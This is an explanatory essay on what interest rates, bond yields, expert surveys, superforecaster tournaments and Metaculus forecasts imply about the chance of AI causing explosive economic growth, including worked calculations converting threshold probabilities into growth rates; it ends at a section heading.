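Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set ρ at 1% and θ at 1. Growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is roughly normal for a rich country, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists disagree a lot about θ. At 30% growth, values from 0.5 to 5 give rates from 16% to 151%, and even 16% would be extraordinarily high.

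Fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. In the formula, this makes ρ larger. High real rates could therefore reflect expectations of either a boom or extinction, but low rates are evidence that investors expect neither. Share prices are harder to interpret, since a boom might raise them and extinction would make them worthless.

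When Chow and colleagues first made this argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. To check that real rates reflect growth, they looked at inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few independent periods to compare. However, Chow and colleagues found a similar link using professional forecasts from 89 countries.

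Halperin repeated the argument in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March. The 30-year real rate that morning was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thinks this rules out the possibility that markets confidently expect 30% growth any time soon. It can't rule out that they expect 5% growth, because ordinary changes in monetary policy move interest rates as much as that expectation would.

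### A small chance of a boom barely moves the rate

The simple Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. Real investors have to price in several possible growth rates, which makes a large difference to the interest rate.

Suppose that consumption will grow by 1.5% a year for the next 30 years. With Chow and colleagues' values for ρ and θ, a bond that pays one dollar at the end is worth 47 cents today. Now suppose instead that growth jumps to 30% for the last ten years. People will then be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them, and the bond is worth only 4 cents. If investors think there is a 20% chance of the boom, they will pay

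0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 4 = 38.4 cents,

or 38.8 cents without rounding. The interest rates that follow from these prices are:

| Chance of ten years of 30% growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 11.3% |

Investors who were sure of a boom would push the rate far above any recent level. But a 20% chance of one adds only 0.7 percentage points, because the bond keeps nearly all its value in the other 80% of cases. Halperin says that long-term rates have risen by three to four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. A change of 0.7 points could easily go unnoticed in a rise that large. So a real rate of 2.75% is strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they could still give it a probability similar to the one implied by the 2026 wager.

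The link between growth and interest rates could also be weaker than the Ramsey rule suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades to their lives, an extra dollar might stay valuable to them however rich they become, so they would still want to save. The same could happen if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours.

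Uncertainty can lower rates too, because people save more when they are worried about the future. In the simplest version of the model, with θ equal to 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. The standard deviation of growth would then have to be about 45 percentage points to cancel out the effect of an extra ten percentage points of expected growth. That is an enormous amount of uncertainty, but it may not be absurd with AI.

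### What happens to bonds when AI improves

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell after companies released new AI models. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. The paper's latest version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

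They also used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around it. The falls in yields were concentrated around these releases, and removing any one, two or three of them didn't change the pattern.

Taken at face value, this means that investors become more pessimistic about growth when AI improves. With θ equal to 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. These effects are implausibly large when added up. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculates that the 2023 and 2024 releases in an earlier version of the study would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage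 points. For that, expected growth would have had to fall by 0.6 to 3 points, at a time when AI was improving faster than most people had predicted.

Björkegren then added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to a sample that had consisted almost entirely of closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release but rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. Across all 47 models the effect was roughly zero. Forecasts of AGI's arrival date moved similarly around both kinds of release, so news about AGI can't easily explain the difference in yields. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. With so few releases, either pattern might be a coincidence.

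Yields might also fall because investors expect faster growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than public spending, so the government can repay its debts more easily and its bonds become more attractive. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. The falls of less than 0.1 points around AI releases would then reflect a tiny improvement in the growth outlook. This explanation works for modest changes in growth, but we can infer little from it about how yields would move if investors expected 30% growth.

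The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who own more capital when transformative AI arrives will control more of the AI workers. People therefore compete to own capital, and bonds must pay more to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. In his later model, described in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this kind of model, AI can shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. A low interest rate would then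 indicate that the gains from growth were going to people other than these savers.

Companies' investment plans seem to imply much faster growth than bond yields do. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity might have to nearly triple to justify the roughly $1 trillion that large technology companies are betting on AI. Halperin thinks the companies and the bond market could both be right. He finds it plausible that AI companies will make a great deal of money during a surge like that of the late 1990s, when American growth reached about 4%, with growth staying far below 30%.

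## Surveys of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

A survey can ask separately how quickly AI will improve and how that improvement would affect the economy, whereas a bond price or the odds of a bet combine the two opinions. In the most detailed such survey so far, Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. All the survey's growth forecasts are for the United States.

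### Who took part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, and 147 of them (about 3%) completed it. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Only 27 of the AI experts work at AI companies, and the other 25 are policy researchers, mostly at think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute already had contacts among superforecasters, and 38 of the 54 it approached took part. The survey also included 401 members of the general public.

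The low response isn't surprising, because the survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, and the best written explanations won prizes. There was no prize for accuracy, and the forecasts for the late 2040s can't be checked for more than twenty years.

Of the economists, 43 came from a list of people who study growth and technology, 24 from a list of people who study AI, and only two from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The respondents were less experienced and more often European than the economists invited. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, so that one respondent counted thirteen times as much as another. This lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

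Weighting can't correct for differences in economists' interest in AI. Those willing to spend a working day forecasting its effects probably take it more seriously than those who ignored the invitation. If so, the survey overstates how much growth the profession as a whole expects.

### The three scenarios

Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
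|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Labs that run largely by themselves and improve existing technologies | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person about eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
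| Household robots | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slower than most people | Can do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Can work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

AI counts as having one of these abilities only if it can do the task as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay. This standard is stricter than some of Metaculus' AGI criteria, which require only a single demonstration.

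The rapid scenario covers everything from systems that fall a little short of AGI to superintelligence. Respondents imagined a panel of experts looking back from the end of 2030 and choosing the description that fits best, then estimated how likely the panel was to choose each one. The panel could choose "rapid" even if robots were still clumsy, as long as "moderate" fitted worse, and would have to choose it if AI had gone far beyond the description.

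On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a 16% chance, superforecasters 13% and the general public 18%.

### The growth questions

Each respondent forecast average annual growth in real GDP over two five-year periods, one beginning at the start of 2025 and the other at the start of 2045. They first gave an unconditional forecast, which took account of everything they believed about AI and the rest of the economy, and then a forecast conditional on each scenario.

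Respondents gave only a median for the slow and moderate scenarios, but added 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. A 90th percentile of 7% means the respondent sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth period, 2025–29, ends almost a year before that. This makes the answers harder to interpret, because a forecast for 2025–29 under rapid progress covers the years leading up to very capable AI, when most of the abilities described might not exist yet.

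The later period has a different problem, because the scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until 2030 can still expect AGI in 2038, and their "slow" forecast for 2045–49 would include its effects. This brings the forecasts for the three scenarios closer together. A question about growth in the five years after AGI would probably produce a bigger difference.

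The survey also treats extinction differently from Metaculus' series on the five years after AGI, which mostly excludes it. Respondents who thought human economic activity might have ceased were told to enter growth of −100% for the relevant percentile. A respondent who gave that outcome a 5% chance would not have entered −100% anywhere, because even the 10th percentile lies above the worst 5% of outcomes. The risk would only have lowered their three percentiles somewhat.

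### What each group expects

These are the median forecasts of annual growth:

| Group | Unconditional, 2025–29 | Unconditional, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
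| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The figure of about 4% for "experts" that often appears in summaries is the median of the economists and AI experts taken together.

Economists expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s, while AI experts expect it to add more than two. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is still less than a fifth of the 30% that Davidson considered. According to Karger and colleagues, the last ten-year period in which American growth averaged more than 3.5% was 1992–2001. Growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing faster then, so income per person could still rise faster with 3.5% growth in the 2040s than it did in those years.

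Two official long-run projections put American growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%, about a percentage point below the economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5%. AI explains only part of this difference, since economists still expect growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario.

The increase in American growth that economists forecast is probably a better guide to world growth than the level they forecast. American GDP has recently grown by about 2.4% a year, while the world economy has grown by more than 3%. If rapid AI progress raised growth by one percentage point everywhere, world growth would be a little over 4%.

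In their written explanations, economists gave many reasons for their low growth forecasts, most often the time firms take to adopt new technology. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This resembles Benjamin Jones's objection to Davidson, and Davidson's reply applies here too. Respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to make scientific discoveries that would outweigh everything else. A few of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if, for instance, much production took place in space.

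### The minority that expects 10% or more

The AI experts disagreed with one another more than the economists did, which the medians don't show. Under rapid progress, the middle half of the AI experts' best guesses for growth in the late 2040s ranged from 3.1% to 10.0%, and a quarter were 10% or more. The middle half of the economists' best guesses ranged from 3.0% to 4.5%.

To keep such disagreement visible, Karger and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to each person's three percentiles and averaged the curves within each group. The resulting pooled distributions give these chances that growth in 2045–49 will average more than 10% a year:

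| Group | Unconditional | Under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 0.8% | 7.4% |

An economist whose percentiles matched the group's medians (1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%) would have a bell curve with well under a 1% chance of growth above 10%. The group's 5% therefore comes mostly from a minority with much higher forecasts. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results because there is evidence that this makes combined forecasts more accurate. Medians seem right for a best guess, but the pooled figures are better for judging how likely a boom is, because a median ignores how extreme the minority's forecasts are.

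Even the pooled figures give little information about explosive growth, because Karger and colleagues capped the distributions at 10% to keep a few very high forecasts from dominating the results. Growth of 11% and growth of 40% therefore look the same. A quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile well above the cap, at 15.9% or more.

The bell curve also describes beliefs about a boom poorly. On the curve of the typical economist above, growth of 30% would be about eleven standard deviations from the average, which makes it practically impossible. But that economist could think there is a 2% chance of 30% growth and still give the same three percentiles.

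This may be why the two columns of the table are slightly inconsistent. AI experts give rapid progress a 16% chance and, if it happens, give growth above 10% a 10.4% chance. Multiplying these implies an unconditional chance of at least 1.7%, but the table has 1.4%. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 0.7%, but the table has 0.4%. The multiplication is rough because it ignores any link between how likely a person thinks rapid progress is and how much growth they expect from it, but it suggests that the unconditional figures are somewhat too low.

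### Could the survey have made the forecasts too cautious?

Respondents saw a graph of past American growth while they entered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept some answers too close to the historical rate. No comparison group answered without the graph, so the size of the effect is unknown. The graph could have lowered everyone's forecasts, but it can't easily explain why AI experts expected more growth than economists, since both groups saw it.

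Good forecasters usually start from the historical record, and superforecasters cited past growth trends more than anything else in their explanations. Relying on these trends is a problem only if AI makes them a poor predictor of future growth, and respondents disagree about whether it will.

The consistency checks may have had a small effect in the same direction. Karger and colleagues looked for contradictory answers, such as an unconditional forecast below the forecasts for all three scenarios, and for surprising numbers, including growth below −2% or above 30%. They emailed the experts and superforecasters who had given such answers and invited them to reconsider, but made clear that they didn't have to change anything. Someone who really expected explosive growth could therefore have been asked to check their answer.

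Karger and colleagues left all of a person's growth forecasts for the period out of the main analysis if their unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of their three conditional ones. Together, the revisions and exclusions lowered the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.5% to 4.0%. The AI experts' median fell from 5.4% to 5.3%, and the economists' didn't change.

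A bigger reason for the low forecasts is that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and the instructions warned that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using it. Even under rapid progress, in which AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of Americans' working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

The 3.5% is a legitimate forecast, but it is easy to misread because it combines a view of how much AI would raise output with a view of how widely people would use it. An economist could expect 10% growth once such AI was used everywhere and still answer 3.5% if they thought that was many decades away.

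### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists and AI researchers would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

The published estimates fit this view quite well. The assumptions Cunningham lists beside them describe very different technologies, so similar growth rates would be surprising. Acemoglu's estimate assumes that firms can profitably use AI for 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs leaves out robots and assumes that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. Korinek and Suh's 18% estimate assumes full automation.

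Karger and colleagues tested the claim by dividing the variance of the growth forecasts (the square of their standard deviation) into four parts. For the economists' forecasts for 2045–49, the shares are:

| | Uncertainty in each person's own forecast | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| Which scenario happens | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own large uncertainty about growth. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario accounts for 19.4% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is accounts for only 0.3%. These shares correspond to standard deviations in growth rates of about one percentage point and about 0.1 points. The AI experts' forecasts have the same pattern, with shares of 31.1% and 0.4%.

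The result depends heavily on how much growth the respondents expect from rapid progress. The variance due to disagreement about AI progress is

Var(p) × (g_rapid − g_other)²

where p is the probability that each person gives to rapid progress, and the two g's are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it. If rapid progress makes little difference to growth, disagreement about its probability can't matter much either.

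Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters who expect AI to matter a great deal:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with rapid progress | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Their forecasts average about 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.2% without it. Disagreement about AI progress now accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%, so Cunningham would be right about these two.

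The surveyed economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so disagreement about the chance of rapid progress has little effect on their growth forecasts. If they instead expected 30% growth with rapid progress and 2.5% without it, a typical disagreement of ten percentage points about that chance would change their forecasts by 2.75 points. The survey is therefore good evidence that these economists disagree mainly about economics. It is much weaker evidence about why Acemoglu's estimate is so far from Epoch's, because most of the respondents' forecasts are closer to Acemoglu's.

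The calculation also misclassifies some disagreement. It compares rapid progress with everything else, because respondents gave only medians for the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagree a lot about how likely these two are. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. Correcting this wouldn't change the conclusion, because growth differs by only 0.8 points between the two scenarios and the disagreement could account for only about 1% of the variance.

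Some respondents' answers also implied a negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, which is impossible. This happens when someone thinks rapid progress is fairly likely and would make growth very uncertain, but gives a narrow range for their unconditional forecast. Karger and colleagues excluded these answers, which made up 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, and about 40% of the general public's answers on growth. Excluding them may have removed some of the people who expect AI to matter most.

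Respondents may also have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. For example, some might have taken rapid progress to include excellent robots, and others only excellent software. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the scenario's description mostly did so in the same way, assuming better software and worse robots than it described.

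A more serious difficulty is that the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then can disagree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. Among AI experts, the share of the variance due to disagreement within scenarios rises from 14% for 2025–29 to 31% for 2045–49, as we would expect if they disagreed about AI in the 2030s and 2040s. The forecasts for 2025–29 avoid this problem, but that period ends before the AI in the scenarios has to exist, so neither period is a clean test of Cunningham's claim.

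It may also be hard to separate respondents' views about economics from their views about AI. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything humans do. The draft concludes that this might happen and that things would then "go bananas". If a specialist can work in the field for that long without fully imagining the scenario, some of the survey's respondents probably also failed to do so in eight hours. They would have answered a question about AI that surpasses people while thinking of something closer to today's software. Their low forecasts would then partly reflect their views about AI, even if they appeared to be about economics.

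### A repeat of the survey

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the same questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers questions about AI every month. The answers came from 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. The median forecasts were:

| Group | Chance of rapid progress, main survey | Chance of rapid progress, LEAP | Growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress, main survey | Growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress, LEAP |
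|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Economists on the panel thought rapid progress was twice as likely as economists in the main survey did, but their unconditional growth forecast for the late 2040s was only half a percentage point higher, at 3.0%. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have become more optimistic about AI progress over the winter. The difference could also come from who took part, since the two surveys recruited their experts separately and overlapped in time.

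The panel also included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main survey. Their median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 5.5%, close to that of the AI experts, so the difference between economists and people who work on AI is probably not peculiar to the 52 AI experts in the main survey. The forecasts of superforecasters, who have no professional stake in either field, are closer to those of the economists.

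### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the same institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered the whole world and a much longer period. Superforecasters and subject experts forecast alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave about a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100.

Superforecasters gave about a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would consider AGI to exist by 2100, so doubts about AGI's arrival do not explain why they thought growth above 15% unlikely. If a boom requires AGI, their 3% chance of such growth implies a chance of roughly 4% that it follows AGI (3 divided by 75), although dividing one median by another is only approximate. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, gave a 58% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI.

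Differences in wording couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the superforecasters might give a higher figure today, but their view of growth doesn't seem to have changed much. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave only a 5.6% chance that American growth would exceed 10% under rapid AI progress.

### How accurate have these groups been?

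Superforecasters have been much less accurate on AI than on the short-run questions that earned them the name. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 forecasts with outcomes by mid-2025. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

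Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd, who was more optimistic than most people, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

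These errors are a good reason to think rapid progress is more likely than the survey's respondents did, but that alone changes the growth forecast little. If we raise the economists' probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and keep their conditional forecasts, expected growth in the late 2040s rises from about 2.6% to 3.0%. Even if rapid progress were certain, it would be only 3.5%. It matters more whether the conditional forecasts are also too low, and nobody has a track record on those because no economy has yet had AI of this kind.

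The errors about AI could still be relevant if errors in growth forecasts have the same cause. Forecasters who rely on past trends will miss a sudden acceleration, whether in test scores or in GDP. Superforecasters relied on past growth more than the other groups did, and they also made some of the largest errors about AI. This is a reason to raise their conditional growth forecasts somewhat.

Rapid gains on AI benchmarks aren't a reason to raise growth forecasts very far. A new model can double the best score on a benchmark within months, but US economic growth has stayed close to its long-run average for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. People who expected that growth to continue were usually right. Gascon (2025), in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, judged professional forecasts for 2025 "rather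 accurate", even though AI was improving quickly that year.

Accuracy in a normal year is also weak evidence of accuracy about the 2040s, and economists can misjudge growth even one quarter ahead. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?*, forecasting models, betting markets and expert surveys all predicted annualised growth of well over 2% for the last quarter of 2025. The first official estimate was 1.4%, and a revision lowered it to 0.5%.

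AI companies' revenue is more closely tied to economic growth than AI's abilities are, since it also depends on people paying for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. So superforecasters underestimated the spread of AI through the economy as well as its abilities. However, $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and customers would otherwise have spent much of it on something else. Revenue could double several times before it visibly affected growth.

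The 2026 survey will provide a better test, because respondents also forecast American growth over the year to the last quarter of 2026 and the revenue of the largest AI company at the end of December. Both figures should be available in the spring of 2027. If the respondents who forecast revenue most accurately also forecast the highest growth in the rapid scenario, that would be some reason to trust their growth forecasts over the median.

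## Turning a threshold probability into annual growth rates

Forecasters on Metaculus give a 58% chance that world GDP will grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect American growth to average 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the first is a probability and the second is a growth rate. Converting the probability into a rate requires assumptions that neither group supplied. Depending on those assumptions, the same 58% can correspond to steady growth of 4% a year or of more than 25% a year.

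### The chance in a single year

If an event has probability P of happening within T years, and is equally likely in every year in which it hasn't happened yet, its yearly probability (the hazard rate) is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For the Metaculus forecast of 58% over 15 years, the annual hazard is 1 − 0.42^(1/15) = 5.6%. Dividing 58% by 15 gives 3.9%, which is too low because the hazard applies only to futures in which the event hasn't happened yet.

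The 5.6% is a hazard, not a growth rate. It would be the same if the question had asked about growth of 300% and the answer had still been 58%.

The same formula works for the 2026 wager on 15% growth in American GDP per person. Its odds imply a 20% chance over about 7.4 years, or 3.0% a year.

A constant hazard also implies a 25% chance of a year with 30% growth within five years of human-level AI and a 44% chance within ten. Metaculus forecasters didn't give those figures, and they may think growth that fast is much more likely in some years than in others.

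### Three economies that reach 30%

Each of these economies would settle the Metaculus question as "yes":

| Growth over 15 years | Output at the end (start = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year at 30%, fourteen at 3% | 2.0 | 4.6% |
| Seven years at 3%, eight at 30% | 10.0 | 16.6% |
| Fifteen years at 30% | 51.2 | 30.0% |

Each average is a compound rate, the constant annual growth rate that would produce the same final output. For the first economy, the rate is (1.30 × 1.03^14)^(1/15) − 1 = 4.6%. Someone certain that growth will reach 30% could therefore expect the economy to double or to grow fiftyfold.

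The same is true of the wager in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. If GDP per person grows by 15% in one year and by 2% in six others, the fast-growth side wins, although average growth is only 3.8%. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for GDP growth, but Moll could lose the bet even if they are right about the average.

### Building an expected path

To get a growth rate from the 58%, we need to know when the boom starts, how long it lasts and how fast the economy grows without it. Suppose the hazard is 5.6% every year, a boom means growth of exactly 30% until the end of the 15 years, and growth is otherwise 3%. Average growth in any year is then

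3% + 27% × (chance that the boom has begun)

| Year after human-level AI | Chance that the boom has begun | Average growth in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 44% | 14.9% |
| 15 | 58% | 18.7% |

In every possible future, growth is 3% until the boom starts and 30% afterwards, so none of them has the smooth acceleration that this seems to show.

The length of the boom makes an enormous difference. Here are the results if everything else stays the same:

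| Length of the boom | Average output after 15 years (start = 1) | Equivalent steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.8 | 4.0% |
| Five years, or until the window ends | 3.3 | 8.3% |
| Until the window ends | 11.9 | 18.0% |

When the boom starts matters about as much. If it has a 58% chance of starting and then lasts until the end of the window, the equivalent steady growth rate is 25.5% when it can start only in the first year and 4.0% when it can start only in the last.

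Growth could also differ from 3% in the futures without a boom. If the boom lasts one year and growth is otherwise 10% instead of 3%, the equivalent steady rate rises from 4.0% to 10.7%. The 58% probability doesn't measure growth below the threshold, which could matter more than the boom.

### Mean, median, rates and levels

Even with all these assumptions fixed, the forecast's "average growth rate" depends on how the average is taken. Suppose the boom lasts until the window ends. Averaging growth across possible futures for each year, and then across the years, gives 12.5%. In the median future, the boom starts in year 12 and output ends up 4.0 times as large, which is growth of 9.6% a year. Average output across possible futures at the end of the window is 11.9 times the starting level, which is equivalent to growth of 18.0% a year.

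Averaging output gives a higher figure because fast growth compounds. Suppose the economy is equally likely to grow by 3% or by 30% a year for 15 years. The average rate is 16.5%, and an economy growing at that rate would become 9.9 times as large. But the average of the two final outputs is

(1.6 + 51.2) / 2 = 26.4

which is equivalent to growth of 24.4% a year. Over 30 years the equivalent rate is 27%, because the fast future accounts for nearly all of the average output.

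The right figure depends on the purpose. Average output is right for estimating quantities such as the expected size of the tax base. The median is better for describing what will probably happen. Both can be misleading about people's wellbeing. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as in the simplest version of the interest-rate argument, we should average the logarithms of output. In the example with two futures, this gives 15.7%.

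### Adding the date of AGI

A forecast for the 15 years after AGI covers different calendar years depending on when AGI arrives. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the median Metaculus date for general AI moved from 2062, as forecast in 2020, to 2032, as forecast in April 2026. A 58% chance of explosive growth within 15 years after AGI doesn't imply a 58% chance by 2047, because there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2032, and the boom would then have less time to begin.

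The correct calculation goes through each possible arrival date:

P(boom by year Y) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year s) × P(boom within Y − s years of AGI)

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of 2032, a 30% chance of arriving at the end of 2042 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2047. With a constant hazard, the chance of a 30% year by the end of 2047 is

0.5 × 58% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.2 × 0% = 36.5%

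We would also have to add the chance of a boom without AGI. Average output over those 15 years would rise 6.9-fold instead of 11.9-fold, again assuming a boom lasts until 2047.

The formula becomes less reliable if the effect of AGI depends on when it arrives. The Metaculus growth question opened in January 2020, when the median forecaster expected general AI to arrive four decades later. Someone picturing the economy of the 2060s, with its robots and power stations, might give a lower probability of passing the growth threshold if AGI arrived in 2032. People who expect AGI soon may also expect it to have larger effects, so combining one group's dates with another group's growth forecasts could produce a view that nobody holds.

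### From growth rates back to a threshold

The conversion also works in the other direction if forecasters give several points of a distribution. In mid-2025, the Metaculus forecast for average growth in the five years after AGI had quartiles of 3.9% and 23.3% and a median of 9.4%. The upper quartile is about 2.5 times the median, and the median is about 2.4 times the lower quartile. This suggests a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the growth rate follows a bell curve. A quartile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

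σ = ln(23.3 / 3.9) / (2 × 0.674) = 1.32

The probability of growth above 30% is then

1 − Φ((ln 30 − ln 9.4) / 1.32) = 19%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Forecasters also gave a 2.5% chance of growth above 100%, while the lognormal curve gives 3.7%, so its upper tail is slightly too fat. This error has little effect on the chance of growth above 30%, which is 18% under a curve drawn through the upper quartile and the forecasters' 2.5%. The lognormal also assigns no probability to negative growth, although forecasters gave a 3.1% chance that the economy would shrink by more than 5% a year. Using quartiles from a different date (3.5% and 19.2%, with a median of 8.6%) lowers the chance of growth above 30% to 16%.

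The mean is much less robust than the median. On the fitted curve, the median is 9.4% and the mean is 22.6%, with about a third of the mean coming from the 3.7% chance of growth above 100%. Quoting the median as "expected growth" therefore leaves out most of what these forecasters think AGI could do, but the mean depends heavily on the outcomes they have probably thought about least.

### Do the Metaculus answers agree?

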